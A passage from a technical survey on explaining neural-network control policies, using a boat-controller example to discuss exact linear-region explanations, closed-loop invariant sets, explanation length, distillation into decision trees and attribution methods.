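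Bassan and colleagues find the smallest explanation by computing a smallest hitting set of the contrastive explanations, which are the sets of variables that could change an action. A change that works at one step in isolation may be impossible in the run, so they sort these changes by what each requires of earlier steps. The boat example is a run of five decisions, again at (0.9, 0.9), in which the first reading is not in doubt.

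- Raising the closing speed above 2 would change the fifth decision. It can't rise that far in one second, so the second, third and fourth readings have to change too, for example to 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8. This change is dependent.
- Waves above two metres would also change the fifth decision, but they can only reach 1.3 metres by then. This change is spurious, and the explanation doesn't have to guard against it.
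- If a new vessel could suddenly appear ahead, the closing speed could jump, and the fifth reading could change by itself. The change would then be independent.

The search works backwards from a change at one step, using a verifier to check whether the change is possible with the previous state unchanged. If not, it tries changing variables in the previous state as well, and continues towards the start of the run. In the worst case this takes time exponential in the number of steps, but it avoids encoding k copies of the network in a single query.

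The tests used GridWorld, where an agent crosses a ten-by-ten grid with obstacles, and TurtleBot, a wheeled robot with seven distance sensors. GridWorld states have eight variables and TurtleBot states have nine. The table compares searches for the smallest explanation, and its averages include only the runs that finished.

| System | Method | Variables in explanation | Seconds | Runs finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
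| GridWorld | Each step separately | 35 | 4 | 98.3% |
| GridWorld | Backwards, with transition constraints | 7 | 39 | 99.7% |
| TurtleBot | Each step separately | 17 | 77 | 100% |
| TurtleBot | Backwards, with transition constraints | 5 | 267 | 96.8% |

The GridWorld runs averaged about five steps, or about 40 readings, and explaining each step separately left out very few of them. In one run of eight steps, five of the 64 readings were enough to determine the whole path: part of the agent's location at the start and one obstacle sensor at the sixth step. A minimal explanation, which need not be the smallest one, takes less computation to find. With transition constraints, minimal explanations averaged 18 readings in GridWorld and 6 on TurtleBot, compared with 34 and 24 when each step was explained separately.

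Bassan and colleagues also used LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that estimate how much each input matters, to select the same number of variables. For a single decision, between 2% and 23% of these selections guaranteed the action. For longer runs, at most 2.1% did. The test is severe because it allows no spare variables and neither method is designed to find sufficient sets, but it does show that people shouldn't read LIME and SHAP rankings as guarantees.

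The TurtleBot result depends on a simple model of motion. In every step except perhaps the last, the robot turns 30 degrees on the spot, so each distance reading shifts by one sensor and most of the next readings follow from the current ones. This would no longer hold if someone walked past. An explanation may be false if the transition constraints rule out something that can happen, whereas constraints that allow too much make it longer but leave it true.

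An explanation of this kind may refer to readings that come after the first decision, such as the sensor reading at the sixth step. *Formal Explanations of Neural Network Policies for Planning* (Selvey, Grastien and Thiébaux, 2023) instead traces everything back to the initial state. In its example, Yvette has to cross a toll road with neither cash nor a pass. Her policy sends her to a cash machine, where she withdraws money if it is sunny and buys an expensive pass online if it isn't. The weather belongs in the explanation of the whole trip, but an explanation of the first decision alone would miss this odd rule because the weather doesn't affect that decision.

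The algorithm starts with the full initial state and tries leaving out one variable at a time. It carries the remaining known values forward through the actions and checks at each step whether they still force the policy's choice. If an action overwrites the missing variable, the algorithm can stop checking, because the old value no longer matters. It needs at most one check per variable per decision, and each check involves only one copy of the network.

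On four standard planning problems, this was five to ten times faster than encoding the whole sequence at once. In Gripper, where a robot carries balls between two rooms in up to 41 actions, most explanations needed a quarter of the facts about the initial state.

The method assumes that every action has a known result and sets variables to fixed values, such as "has cash". It therefore can't be applied to the boat, whose speed after slowing down depends on its speed before. Selvey and colleagues suggest extending the method to learned models of the environment and random outcomes.

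More recent work has also shifted to the question of what the controller should have done. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on a 2021 idea of searching for a sequence that differs from the actual one in at most k actions and has a better outcome. For the boat and the barge, the answer would be to slow down in time. This is useful after an accident, but it doesn't explain why the controller didn't slow down.

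### Regions of the closed loop

Region geometry can describe behaviour over time if the dynamics are piecewise affine too. In each region the controller's output is then an affine function of the state, and the next state is an affine function of the state and that output. Combining the two gives

x⁺ = Cx + d

where x⁺ is the next state and C and d are constant within a region. The closed loop is a piecewise affine map from each state to the next, and an engineer can study its regions like those of the network.

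A small example shows what we can prove with such a map. It keeps the earlier limits for KEEP and assumes that, while the boat slows down, its closing speed falls by at least 0.4 each second until it reaches zero. The boat can start from any state where x₁ + x₂ is at most 4.

- If the boat keeps its speed, the sum is at most 3, so one second later it is at most 3.4.
- If the boat slows down from a closing speed of at least 0.4, the sum falls by at least 0.3, since the waves add no more than 0.1.
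- If it slows down from less than 0.4, the closing speed drops to zero. The waves are never above four metres, so the sum is at most 4.

The sum therefore never exceeds 4. A set of states that the system never leaves is called an invariant set. STOP requires a sum above 5, so from (0.9, 0.9) the boat never stops, and the controller never uses three of its seven regions. The York answer to "why not STOP?" is still true, but it describes states that the boat will not enter.

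This conclusion depends on the dynamics. If the vessel ahead brakes so hard that the closing speed still rises by 0.1 each second while the boat is slowing down, the boat can go from (1.8, 1.2) to (2.8, 2.2) in ten seconds. The two values then sum to 5, and any further rise in the sum makes the boat stop.

Vincent and Schwager used their marching procedure for a much larger analysis of this kind. In it, a network steers an aircraft towards the centreline of a runway as it taxies at 5 metres per second, using pictures from a camera on the wing. The state consists of the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error. The analysis covers distances up to 5 metres and errors up to 15 degrees on either side.

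The closed-loop model joins three networks: one that predicts the picture the camera would take in a given state, the controller, and one that predicts the state a fifth of a second later. Together they form a single ReLU network that maps each state to the next. This is the network whose 93,298 regions took 44 hours to list.

The next step was to look for fixed points, states that the map leaves unchanged. In each region this means solving x = Cx + d and checking that the solution is inside the region. A fixed point is stable if every eigenvalue of C has magnitude below 1, because small deviations then shrink towards zero. In one dimension, for example, x⁺ = 0.5x + 1 has the fixed point 2, and every step halves the distance to it.

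The aircraft's map has three fixed points, two stable and one unstable, so at least one of the stable points is not the intended state, which is on the centreline with no heading error. Which stable point the aircraft settles at depends on its starting state. Explaining a single steering command could not have revealed this behaviour.

Around each stable point, Vincent and Schwager found a small set of states from which the aircraft certainly converges to that point. They then worked backwards, adding the states that lead into this set in one step, in two steps and so on. After 51 steps, or about ten seconds of taxiing, they had a region of attraction for each stable point, meaning a set of states that all eventually lead to that point. Describing the two regions took 13,805 polyhedra.

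Looking several steps ahead in a single calculation makes the number of regions grow quickly. The oscillator model has 248 regions for one step and 33,946 for ten. The oscillator's map is continuous and has a continuous inverse, so the states that lead into a connected set are themselves connected. The search could therefore ignore all but 2,735 regions, which cut the time from 16 minutes to one. The taxiing map is also continuous and has a continuous inverse.

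When a controller picks from a list of actions, as the boat's does, the next state can jump where the action changes, so no ReLU network can reproduce the closed loop exactly. The marching procedure relies on continuity to identify neighbouring regions and would have to be modified to cross such a jump. The closed-loop map is still affine within each combination of region and action, which is why the argument about the boat's invariant set works.

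The taxiing proof is exact for the three joined networks, but two of them only approximate the real world. The picture-predicting network learned from a flight simulator and produces one picture for each state, whereas a real camera's picture also depends on light, weather and dirt on the lens. Runway tests would be needed to show whether a real aircraft would settle at the same two points.

### What a safety argument needs

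Woods and colleagues object that a distilled policy can't guarantee the original network's safety. An exact explanation of one decision can't guarantee it either. The boat crashed even though the explanation about the barge was exact.

A safety argument starts with a requirement, such as staying at least ten metres from other vessels. It then has to show that the requirement holds in every state the boat may encounter, under the boat's real dynamics and with sensor errors. The table shows what each kind of analysis can contribute.

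| Needed for the argument | Explanation of one decision | List of all regions | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| All relevant states | Only the states its conditions cover | Yes, for controllers with few inputs | Yes, for the set of states it searches |
| Behaviour over time | No | Yes, with piecewise affine dynamics | Only if it models the closed loop |
| Evidence that the dynamics are right | No | No | No |
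| Sensing errors | A margin, if the errors have a known limit | The same margin in every region | Yes, if the errors have a known limit |
| Reasons a person can check | Yes, if it is short | Seldom, with thousands of regions | A counterexample if the requirement fails |

For the barge, an engineer would add the distance as a third state variable, even though the controller doesn't receive it. The distance falls by x₁ metres each second while the closing speed stays constant, which is an affine rule. Analysing this closed loop would reveal the collision immediately.

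Most verifiers don't model the loop. Of the approaches that Marzari and colleagues list in their survey, only three analyse several steps, and two of those give probabilistic guarantees. Verifiers that do model the loop need the dynamics or safe bounds on them. They often calculate a set slightly larger than the true set of next states, then start the next step from that larger set, so the excess grows with time. After enough steps, the calculated set may include unsafe states that the system can never reach.

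For verifiers that work with output ranges, the survey's definition counts a violation only if the whole range of possible outputs is unsafe, so a controller that was unsafe in half of the states would pass. A proof of safety has to show that no part of the range is unsafe.

Sensing errors are easier to handle in a local explanation. If each reading may be wrong by up to 0.1, the condition that a reading is at most 1 is certain to hold only if the true value is at most 0.9. For a condition on a sum, the possible errors add up, so x₁ + x₂ < 3 becomes x₁ + x₂ < 2.8. The area covered by the boat's York answer then shrinks from 1 to 0.81. This method doesn't work for a camera, because nobody can give a simple limit on how wrong a picture may be.

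Explanations are more useful for finding faults than for proving that there are none. When a verifier returns a counterexample, an exact explanation shows which conditions led to the bad action and how far they extend, so an engineer can tell whether the problem affects one isolated state or a range of states. After an accident, an investigator with a log of the inputs can reconstruct the reason for every decision.

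An explanation can also expose a rule that nobody intended, like the one about sunshine in Yvette's policy. Selvey and colleagues point out that a variable that looks irrelevant should raise questions if the explanation is minimal in its variables, but is unsurprising otherwise. York answers aren't minimal in their variables, so a strange condition in one isn't necessarily a fault.

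## Making the explanations short enough to read

For a controller with ten inputs, an exact answer may contain twenty inequalities, each involving a weighted sum of all ten inputs. Woods and colleagues concede that their explanations are "arguably not very satisfying" because there are too many constraints and each is too complex. They suggest several remedies, but all have drawbacks, and one can make the answer false.

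### Likeliness and loveliness

Woods and colleagues judge explanations by their "likeliness" and "loveliness", terms from the philosopher Peter Lipton. A likelier explanation is more probable, while a lovelier one would explain more if it were true. Azar's *Λóγος y loveliness* connects likeliness with truth and loveliness with potential understanding.

The York paper defines likeliness as P(X | E), the probability of the event X given the explanation E, and calls this a posterior probability, though the posterior would be P(E | X). The difference doesn't matter for exact explanations, because both probabilities are 1. At (0.9, 0.9), for example, the state certainly satisfies x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1, and the boat certainly keeps its speed when both hold. Both probabilities are also 1 for the full list with its redundant inequalities, and for "both inputs are exactly 0.9". Likeliness therefore can't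 distinguish one exact explanation from another, so the choice depends entirely on loveliness.

Woods and colleagues treat loveliness mostly as brevity. Their wording closely follows that of Sakai, Miyazawa and colleagues (2021), who also tested the idea in *A Framework of Explanation Generation toward Reliable Autonomous Robots*. Participants read explanations of an agent's route through a grid maze, then rated from 1 to 5 how well they could predict the route (likeliness), how succinct the explanation was (loveliness) and how good it was overall. The overall rating correlated strongly with likeliness (0.74) and hardly at all with loveliness (0.08). Among explanations that participants found adequate, however, the succinct ones scored 4.07 overall and the others 3.23. Among inadequate ones, succinctness made no significant difference.

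Brevity therefore seems to help only when the explanation is already sufficient, so there is good reason to start from an exact answer and shorten it. Short explanations can also mislead. The 2018 paper *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* reports psychologist Tania Lombrozo's finding that people preferred one-clause explanations to longer ones, even when the longer ones were more probable. An owner might well prefer "because the closing speed was at most 1" to the boat's full answer, even though the boat slows down at that speed in three-metre waves.

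### How long the list is

Every neuron adds an inequality to an explanation, but the program then removes the redundant ones. Woods and colleagues write that the length of an explanation grows linearly with the size of the network, which is true only before this removal. A controller with four inputs, 128 neurons and three actions starts with 130 inequalities. By the theorem on neighbouring regions, a region needs at most eight of the neuron inequalities on average, and the two that make the chosen action win bring the limit to ten. With 256 neurons, the explanation would start with 258 inequalities, and the limit would still be ten.

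In Gaines and Bi's experiments with four inputs, the average number of neighbours per region also grew only slightly with network size, from 7.32 in networks with 16 neurons to 7.85 in networks with 64. Because these are averages, a particular explanation can still be longer.

The number of inputs matters much more. Each inequality has one weight per input plus a limit, so with d inputs, a region with 2d sides takes 2d(d + 1) numbers to describe. That is 40 numbers for four inputs, 220 for ten and 5,100 for fifty.

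### Inequalities, corners and ranges

The York paper offers a second format, the corners of the region, and prefers it where feasible. It describes the corners as giving the lowest and highest value of each input, but a list of corners is not the same as a list of ranges. For example, the part of region 110 where the boat keeps its speed is a triangle, which a list of ranges cannot describe exactly.

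| Format | Description | Area | Share of that area where the boat slows down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequalities | x₁ > 1, x₂ > 1, x₁ + x₂ < 3 | 0.5 | none |
| Corners | the triangle between (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2) | 0.5 | none |
| Outer ranges | x₁ from 1 to 2, x₂ from 1 to 2 | 1 | half |
| Inner ranges | x₁ from 1 to 1.5, x₂ from 1 to 1.5 | 0.25 | none |

The corners describe the triangle exactly but are hard to use. A reader who has the inequalities can check whether (1.3, 1.4) is in the triangle by adding the two numbers, which gives 2.7, below the limit of 3. A reader who has only the corners must find three weights (here 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4) that add up to 1 and make the point a weighted average of the corners.

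Listing a region's corners is also not generally shorter than listing its sides. A box with ten inputs has 20 sides and 1,024 corners. Woods and colleagues take 2ᴰ as the most corners a region with D inputs can have, but that is the number for a box, and other regions can have more. The boat's region 111 has two inputs and five corners: (3, 1), (4, 1), (4, 4), (1, 4) and (1, 3). Without limits on the inputs, many regions extend forever, and their corners alone don't describe them. For example, the answer x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1 would have a single corner, at (1, 1).

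Only the ranges have a size that depends solely on the number of inputs, but the outer ranges can give a false explanation. For example, they include (1.9, 1.9), where SLOW scores 1.8 and KEEP scores 1, so the boat slows down. The outer ranges are safe only for ruling states out, because a state outside them is certainly outside the region. They are also easy to compute, since they take two linear programs per input and don't require finding the corners.

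Inner ranges are sound, meaning that the boat takes the stated action everywhere inside them. A box satisfies a linear inequality everywhere if its worst corner does, so each inequality becomes one condition on the ends of the ranges. Finding the largest box is then a small optimisation problem. The box must also contain the state that the owner asked about, and the box from 1 to 1.5 does not contain (1.2, 1.7). The largest sound box that does runs from 1 to 1.3 for the closing speed and from 1 to 1.7 for the waves, and covers 42% of the triangle.

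The loss grows quickly with the number of inputs. In d dimensions, a region of the same shape contains the points where each input is above 1 and their sum is below some limit. The largest box inside it covers d!/dᵈ of its volume, which is half for two inputs, 9% for four and 0.04% for ten.

Ranges that a solver extends past the region's borders do better, but they too can shrink to a single value. On the heart-attack network with 13 inputs, Labbaf and colleagues found that about a fifth of the inputs stayed fixed at the patient's exact value. In plots of two inputs at a time, some of these explanations were lines or single points.

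### Merging regions that share an action

Much of an answer's length comes from borders between regions where nothing happens to the action. At (2.5, 1.2) the boat slows down, and the York answer has four conditions:

x₁ ≥ 1

x₂ ≥ 1

x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4

x₁ + x₂ > 3

This piece covers an area of 1.5. Merging it with the neighbouring pieces where the boat also slows down gives 3 < x₁ + x₂ < 5, which has two conditions and covers an area of 7. The whole SLOW region has an area of 8. It isn't convex, so no single list of conditions can describe it, but two more short rules cover the rest: x₁ > 2 with x₁ + x₂ < 5, and x₂ > 2 with x₁ + x₂ < 5. The six pieces become three overlapping rules, and the owner needs to hear only one that applies.

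Merging rules is probably the best of the remedies, because it makes the answer shorter and more general while keeping it exact. But it can take a lot of computation. The program must either list the regions or use a verifier to confirm that no state covered by the merged rule leads to another action, and this check is NP-hard in general.

An older method, described in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (2020), merges regions more freely. It groups nearby regions whose linear functions have similar coefficients, then fits one new linear function to each group. The new functions are easier to read but no longer exact. Comparing coefficients is also the wrong test for a policy, because different functions can lead to the same action. The boat's score for SLOW is 0 in region 000 and x₁ − 1 in region 100, yet the boat keeps its speed in all of region 000 and 40% of region 100. A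 program therefore has to compare the actions themselves.

### Sparser and smaller networks

Woods and colleagues also suggest making the network sparse, so that more of its weights are zero and each inequality involves fewer inputs. This works for the first layer. The boat's condition x₁ ≤ 1 is easy to read because the waves have a weight of zero in h₁. Later steps mix the inputs again. h₁ and h₂ depend on one input each, but SLOW adds them, so the resulting border, x₁ + x₂ = 3, involves both inputs.

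Dropout switches neurons off at random during training and doesn't generally leave zero weights behind. Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, class it among the methods that increase redundancy. They measured how several other techniques affect the number of regions, using networks with two inputs and five layers of 25 neurons that approximate a hilly test function. R² measures accuracy, where 1 is perfect.

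| Network | Average regions | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6,717 | 0.9997 |
| Trained with an L1 penalty on large weights | 8,560 | 0.9998 |
| Region-reduced | 5,670 | 0.988 |
| Pruned by 20% of its neurons, then briefly retrained | 5,154 | 0.864 |
| Smaller network trained to imitate the original | 4,321 | 0.9994 |

Region reduction shifts the constants of neurons that are nearly always on or nearly always off so that they never switch. It also merges neurons with nearly proportional outputs, and adjusts the next layer to compensate for the average error. The reduction took under three seconds, while training the imitator took almost 13 minutes.

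Reducing the number of regions makes each explanation cover more states but doesn't shorten it, because the average number of sides per region depends mainly on the number of inputs. In this experiment, the reduction enlarged the average region by only 18%. R² is also a poor guide for a policy, because a small error in the scores near a border can change the action.

Every other network in the table computes a different function from the original. Explanations of a smaller network are exact if that network steers the boat, but engineers then have to test the controller again. If the original still steers, the explanations describe a copy, and Woods and colleagues criticize distillation for the same reason.

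### Fewer inputs and shorter reports

Another York suggestion is principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces the inputs with a few weighted mixtures that preserve most of the variation in the data. This shortens the list of conditions, but each condition is about a mixture, and translating it into speed and waves brings all the inputs back. PCA also discards information. If the boat's controller received only the sum x₁ + x₂, it couldn't distinguish (2.5, 0), where the boat now slows down, from (1.25, 1.25), where it keeps its speed.

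Designers can make the explanations easier to read by choosing inputs the crew already understands. A condition such as "less than 20 seconds to collision" combines distance and closing speed in one number. The designer then has to decide before training what information the controller needs.

A program can also hold all but two inputs at their present values and explain the decision in terms of those two. This gives a ReLU network with two inputs, whose regions normally have at most four sides on average. Labbaf and colleagues used such two-input slices on the heart-attack network, and in one of them the predicted risk rose as age increased and as blood pressure fell. Such an explanation holds only while the other inputs stay the same.

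Finally, the program can report only the conditions close to the current state, provided it also gives the distance within which this short answer holds. At (1.8, 0.5) the boat keeps its speed, and the full answer is 1 ≤ x₁ < 2 and x₂ ≤ 1. The limit at x₁ = 2 is 0.2 away, and the next nearest, x₂ = 1, is 0.5 away. Within a distance of 0.5, the boat therefore keeps its speed exactly when the closing speed is below 2. Without the distance, the short answer would be false, since the boat slows down at (1.8, 1.5).

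### Cameras and lidar

Even with these methods, the explanations are too long to read when the inputs are raw pixels. For a digit network with 784 pixels, 200 hidden neurons and ten classes, an explanation can have up to 209 inequalities, each with 784 weights and a limit, or about 164,000 numbers in total. Removing redundant inequalities may not help much, because a region with so many inputs can need nearly all of them.

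Even a short list would be hard to interpret, because a pixel has no fixed meaning. If the camera turns slightly, the pixel that showed a buoy now shows water. Lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, is a little easier to interpret. A condition on one beam can be as readable as "nothing within eight metres straight ahead", but a condition on a weighted sum of several hundred beams is unreadable.

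In their study of image networks, Gaines and Bi avoided the problem by analysing only the last layers, which received five or ten features computed by earlier layers. Explanations in terms of those features would be short, but nobody has named the features. A designer could instead use a separate detector that reports the distance and bearing of each vessel. The explanation would then be readable and exact for the controller, but it wouldn't cover the detector's mistakes.

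### What user studies have found

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to the York why-not question. Seventy people watched an agent fail to make coffee in a simple video game because someone had moved, blocked or removed an object. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots, and 37 people also saw, with each snapshot, a generated picture of the state in which the agent would have chosen the right action. Those 37 identified the cause in 64.9% of cases, compared with 26.5% for the others, and reported less mental effort and more trust.

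This is a large effect on a real test of understanding, but the task favoured the pictures. The researchers deliberately trained each agent on one fixed layout, so the picture largely showed that layout and people could spot the difference. A list of inequalities is harder to compare.

In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) studied agents that follow explicit goals and plans, using answers from 104 people about a pancake-making robot and a rescue drone. One group read full explanations, one read contrastive explanations ("why this instead of that?") and one read none. Contrastive explanations produced about half a point more trust than full ones on a five-point scale. People preferred contrastive explanations in two of the six scenarios and full ones in two others, with no significant preference in the rest.

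Neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who had read full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who had read none. Winikoff suspects that long or complex explanations can reduce confidence. If so, the York format could have the same effect. But the study measured trust and self-assessed understanding, and lower confidence isn't necessarily worse.

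The contrast also has to be the one the person had in mind. One explanation compared flipping the pancake with a spatula to throwing it, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Winikoff recommends letting users name the alternative, as the York method does. He also cites a study of autonomous vehicles in which contrastive explanations didn't significantly improve understanding but did help people assign accountability for collisions and near misses, as an accident investigator needs to do.

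People don't always prefer the closest counterfactual. In a pilot with 20 participants, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found that the preferred explanation matched the one chosen by proximity in only 63.81% of cases. The pilot tested explanations of classifiers, so the figure may differ for controllers.

Causal explanations also helped people predict an agent's actions in the action-influence study, but those explanations came from a hand-drawn graph. No published user study appears to have tested explanations built from linear regions, in any format. A simple test would ask people what the boat does at (1.9, 1.9). People given the outer ranges for region 110 should get it wrong, and those given the inequalities would have to add two numbers to get it right.

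## Comparison with other ways of explaining a policy

An engineer who finds the York answers too long can read a simpler policy instead. The usual choice is a decision tree, which arrives at an action through a series of yes-or-no tests. For the boat, a tree only has to test whether each input is above 2:

- If neither input is above 2, KEEP.
- If both are above 2, STOP.
- If only one is above 2, SLOW.

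This tree takes the same action as the network in 87.5% of the input square. In about 3% of the square, all of it in a triangle beside the line x₁ + x₂ = 3, one keeps speed and the other does not. At (1.7, 1.7), for example, the network scores SLOW at 1.4 and KEEP at 1, so it slows the boat down, while the tree keeps the boat at the same speed.

The 3% makes the tree look more accurate than it is, because most of the square is far from that line. In one eighth of the area where the tree chooses KEEP, the network chooses something else. Tests on one input at a time can only approximate a slanted border with steps, and doubling the number of steps only halves the error.

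### Training a tree to imitate a network

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, set out the standard procedure for distilling a network into a tree:

1. Let the network control the system, and record each state with the network's action.
2. Fit a tree to the records.
3. Let the tree control the system, and record the states it reaches, each with the action the network would have taken there.
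4. Add these to the records, fit a new tree, and repeat from step 3.

Stopping after the second step is called behaviour cloning, and the full loop is called DAgger. The boat example shows why the loop helps. Suppose the closing speed and the waves rise from (0.9, 0.9) as fast as the earlier limits allow. The network slows the boat after three seconds, at (1.8, 1.2). The tree slows it only when the closing speed passes 2, after 3.7 seconds, so the boat enters states that the network's own runs may never contain. In the third step, the program computes the network's action in those states. Kohler and colleagues found that DAgger produced better policies than behaviour cloning on the tasks where they compared the two.

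Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama added weights to this loop in VIPER, a 2018 method that later papers often use as a baseline. Each state's weight is proportional to the gap between the network's reward forecasts for its own action and for the worst one, so the tree learns most from states where a mistake could lose a lot of reward. The weight is crude because it considers only the worst mistake. If the boat's scores were reward forecasts, the state (1.5, 1.5) would have a weight of 1 because STOP scores 0, although confusing KEEP with SLOW there would lose no reward.

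DAgger needs only queries to the network and a system or simulator to run the tree in, while VIPER also needs the reward forecasts. VIPER was designed to produce trees that engineers could verify. According to Saulières, a later method called MoËT achieves higher reward and fidelity than VIPER. Fidelity is the share of test states where the copy and the network choose the same action.

A decision tree can be large. The trees in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) have about 1,800 tests at a depth of 15 and 4,200 at a depth of 20. Although a single decision uses at most 15 or 20 of these tests, the whole tree is too long to read. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) therefore uses a DAgger tree only as an intermediate step, from which a program extracts a description of the agent's behaviour.

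### Does a copy have to perform worse?

Woods and colleagues justify their method partly by saying that a distilled policy "necessarily degrades in performance significantly". Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, provide a direct test of this claim by fitting trees with up to 1,024 leaves (end points) to ten trained networks. The table gives average rewards for six of these networks.

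| Task | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d (walking robot) | 3,917 | 1,815 |
| Swimmer (swimming robot) | 355 | 355 |
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 500 | 488 |
| Lunar Lander, separate thrust commands | 149 | 233 |
| Lunar Lander, continuous thrust | 262 | 236 |

The trees lost about half the reward on the running and walking robots. On one version of Lunar Lander, the tree did much better than its network, perhaps because the network had overfitted. On the four tasks not shown, the differences were smaller than the usual variation between episodes.

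Ringer and Tokic then pruned the trees, checking the reward after each cut. For the lander with continuous thrust, a tree with 32 leaves still had a reward of 206. Trees with about 120 leaves had rewards of only 137 to 155, so the smaller tree's result may be partly due to luck.

Kohler and colleagues used distillation to produce about 40,000 copies of policies, including trees, linear functions and small networks. The copies almost always matched the original on simple control tasks, but on average they fell short on simulated robots and Atari games. These averages include trees with only a few tests, so they don't show how well the best copy can do. The best compromise between simplicity and reward was a tree in Pong and a small network in Lunar Lander. No copy solved Seaquest, a game with 180 inputs.

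*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) reports the most striking gain. Its network chooses among 219 switching actions to keep a simulated power grid from overloading. A decision tree with 100 leaves agreed with the network's top action in only 78.3% of test states, yet earned 23.3% more reward than the network. The tree kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 episodes, compared with 37 for the network.

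Part of this gain may come from an uneven comparison. Dmitruka and Freivalds point out that the network was only partly trained and sampled its actions from its output probabilities, while the tree always takes the same action in the same state. The comparison would have been fairer if the network had always taken its most probable action.

A loss of quality may also not show up in the reward. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a tree copied a network that balances a pole with smoothly varying force. The tree kept the pole up, but it switched rapidly between a few fixed force levels, which could wear out a real motor. The paper says the recorded runs mathematically prove that the pole stays within its limits, but they show this only for those runs.

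The York premise is therefore false as a general rule, although large losses occur, especially when a small tree is trained to imitate a complicated policy. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) attributes these losses to imitation itself, which uses a small tree's limited capacity badly. Methods that search directly for a good small tree can do much better than VIPER.

Woods and colleagues' stronger objection is that a copy may not reflect how the original decides. The power-grid case supports this, because the network relied mainly on how heavily each line was loaded, while the tree relied mainly on which elements were connected to which busbar. An operator who used the tree to explain the network's decision would probably give the wrong reason, however well the tree performed. The objection does not apply if the tree itself runs the grid, because the tree is then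 the policy.

### Translating the network exactly

A tree can also compute exactly the same function as the network. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) calls such copies faithful, and calls copies that only fit data empirical. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (Orfanos and Lelis, 2023) constructs a faithful tree for any fully connected ReLU network, using tests on weighted sums of the inputs. These tests produce slanted borders, and trees that use them are called oblique.

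Each level of the tree tests one neuron, with one branch for on and one for off. Along any branch, the earlier neurons are fixed as on or off, so the next neuron's weighted sum is a linear function of the state and can serve as the next test. After the last neuron, every score is also linear, and a few more tests find the highest. The proof shows, layer by layer, that each neuron has the same output in the tree as in the network.

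For the boat, this gives three levels for the neurons and two for comparing scores, or 31 tests and 32 leaves. Removing impossible branches and tests with only one possible result leaves ten tests and 11 leaves, one for each piece of the square that PICE has to search. But four tests are enough to reproduce the policy:

1. If x₁ + x₂ > 5, STOP.
2. Otherwise, if x₁ + x₂ > 3, SLOW.
3. Otherwise, if x₁ > 2, SLOW.
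4. Otherwise, if x₂ > 2, SLOW, and if not, KEEP.

The translation can't find this tree because it starts with the neurons, and none of these four lines is a neuron's boundary.

The inequalities along a state's path through the translated tree are the York list before the program removes redundant ones. The York method computes only that path. This saves a lot of computation, because the full tree for a network with 32 neurons could need 2³², or about 4.3 billion, branches before the scores are compared.

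Orfanos and Lelis kept their trees small by training policy networks with only six neurons. On the running robot, the trees earned 7,741 on average, while VIPER trees of the same depth earned 1,763. VIPER's leaves contain fixed actions, whereas the translated trees have a linear function in each leaf. Linear functions suit robots with continuous controls. A version of VIPER that uses them earned 3,485 on the running robot and beat the six-neuron trees on three of the eight tasks.

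They also trained networks with 32 neurons and removed every branch that the network didn't use in its runs. These policies did best on four of the eight tasks, including the running robot, where they scored 11,428. The paper's figure of 8 to 12 for the depth of the pruned trees is an estimate, the base-2 logarithm of the number of activation patterns that occurred in 100 episodes. This corresponds to about 190 to 5,000 branches. A pruned tree is no longer exact in states that those episodes missed, which may include emergencies.

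At its best, the translation gives a rule that is easy to follow. In a task where a car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, Orfanos and Lelis translated a network with one hidden neuron and simplified the numbers by hand to get "if the car is moving left, accelerate left; otherwise accelerate right". The simplification lowered the average reward only from 92.8 to 92.2. They didn't test whether people could read their larger trees.

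### Scoring the importance of each input

Attribution methods give each input a number that is supposed to show how much it contributed to the decision. The simplest method uses the gradient, which measures how fast a score changes when an input changes slightly. Lim and colleagues note that in a ReLU network, the gradient is the list of coefficients in the region's linear function.

Near (0.9, 0.9) all three of the boat's scores are constant, so the gradient gives both inputs zero importance. This is correct for tiny changes, but an owner could easily conclude that neither closing speed nor waves matter, even though raising either above 2 would make the boat slow down. Increasing closing speed from 0.99 to 1.01 raises its importance for SLOW from 0 to 1, although the action stays the same.

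Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging each input's gradient along a straight line from a reference state to the actual one, then multiplying it by the change in that input. At (2.5, 1.2), with (0, 0) as the reference, the closing speed gets 1.5 of SLOW's score and the waves get 0.2, whereas the plain gradient is the same for both. However, the result depends on the reference. At (0.9, 0.9), both inputs still get zero if the reference is (0, 0), but −3 each if it is (4, 4).

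Two recent methods use the structure of ReLU networks more directly. In *Tapping into the Black Box*, Satkiewicz (2025) argues that gradients are noisy because neurons switch fully on or off between neighbouring regions. The method replaces each neuron's on/off bit with a number between 0 and 1 that grows with the neuron's weighted sum. With the logistic function, for example, the bits for h₁ and h₂ would both become 0.48 at (0.9, 0.9), so both inputs would get the same positive weight for SLOW. The resulting explanation takes nearby regions into account, but it no longer describes the function the network computes at that state.

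The pathwise method of Lim and colleagues works back from the last layer and keeps only the neurons that contribute most to the chosen class. At (2.5, 1.2), a path through h₁ alone would give SLOW a score of 1.5, which beats KEEP. From this the owner learns that the closing speed alone was high enough to rule out KEEP, which the York answer leaves out.

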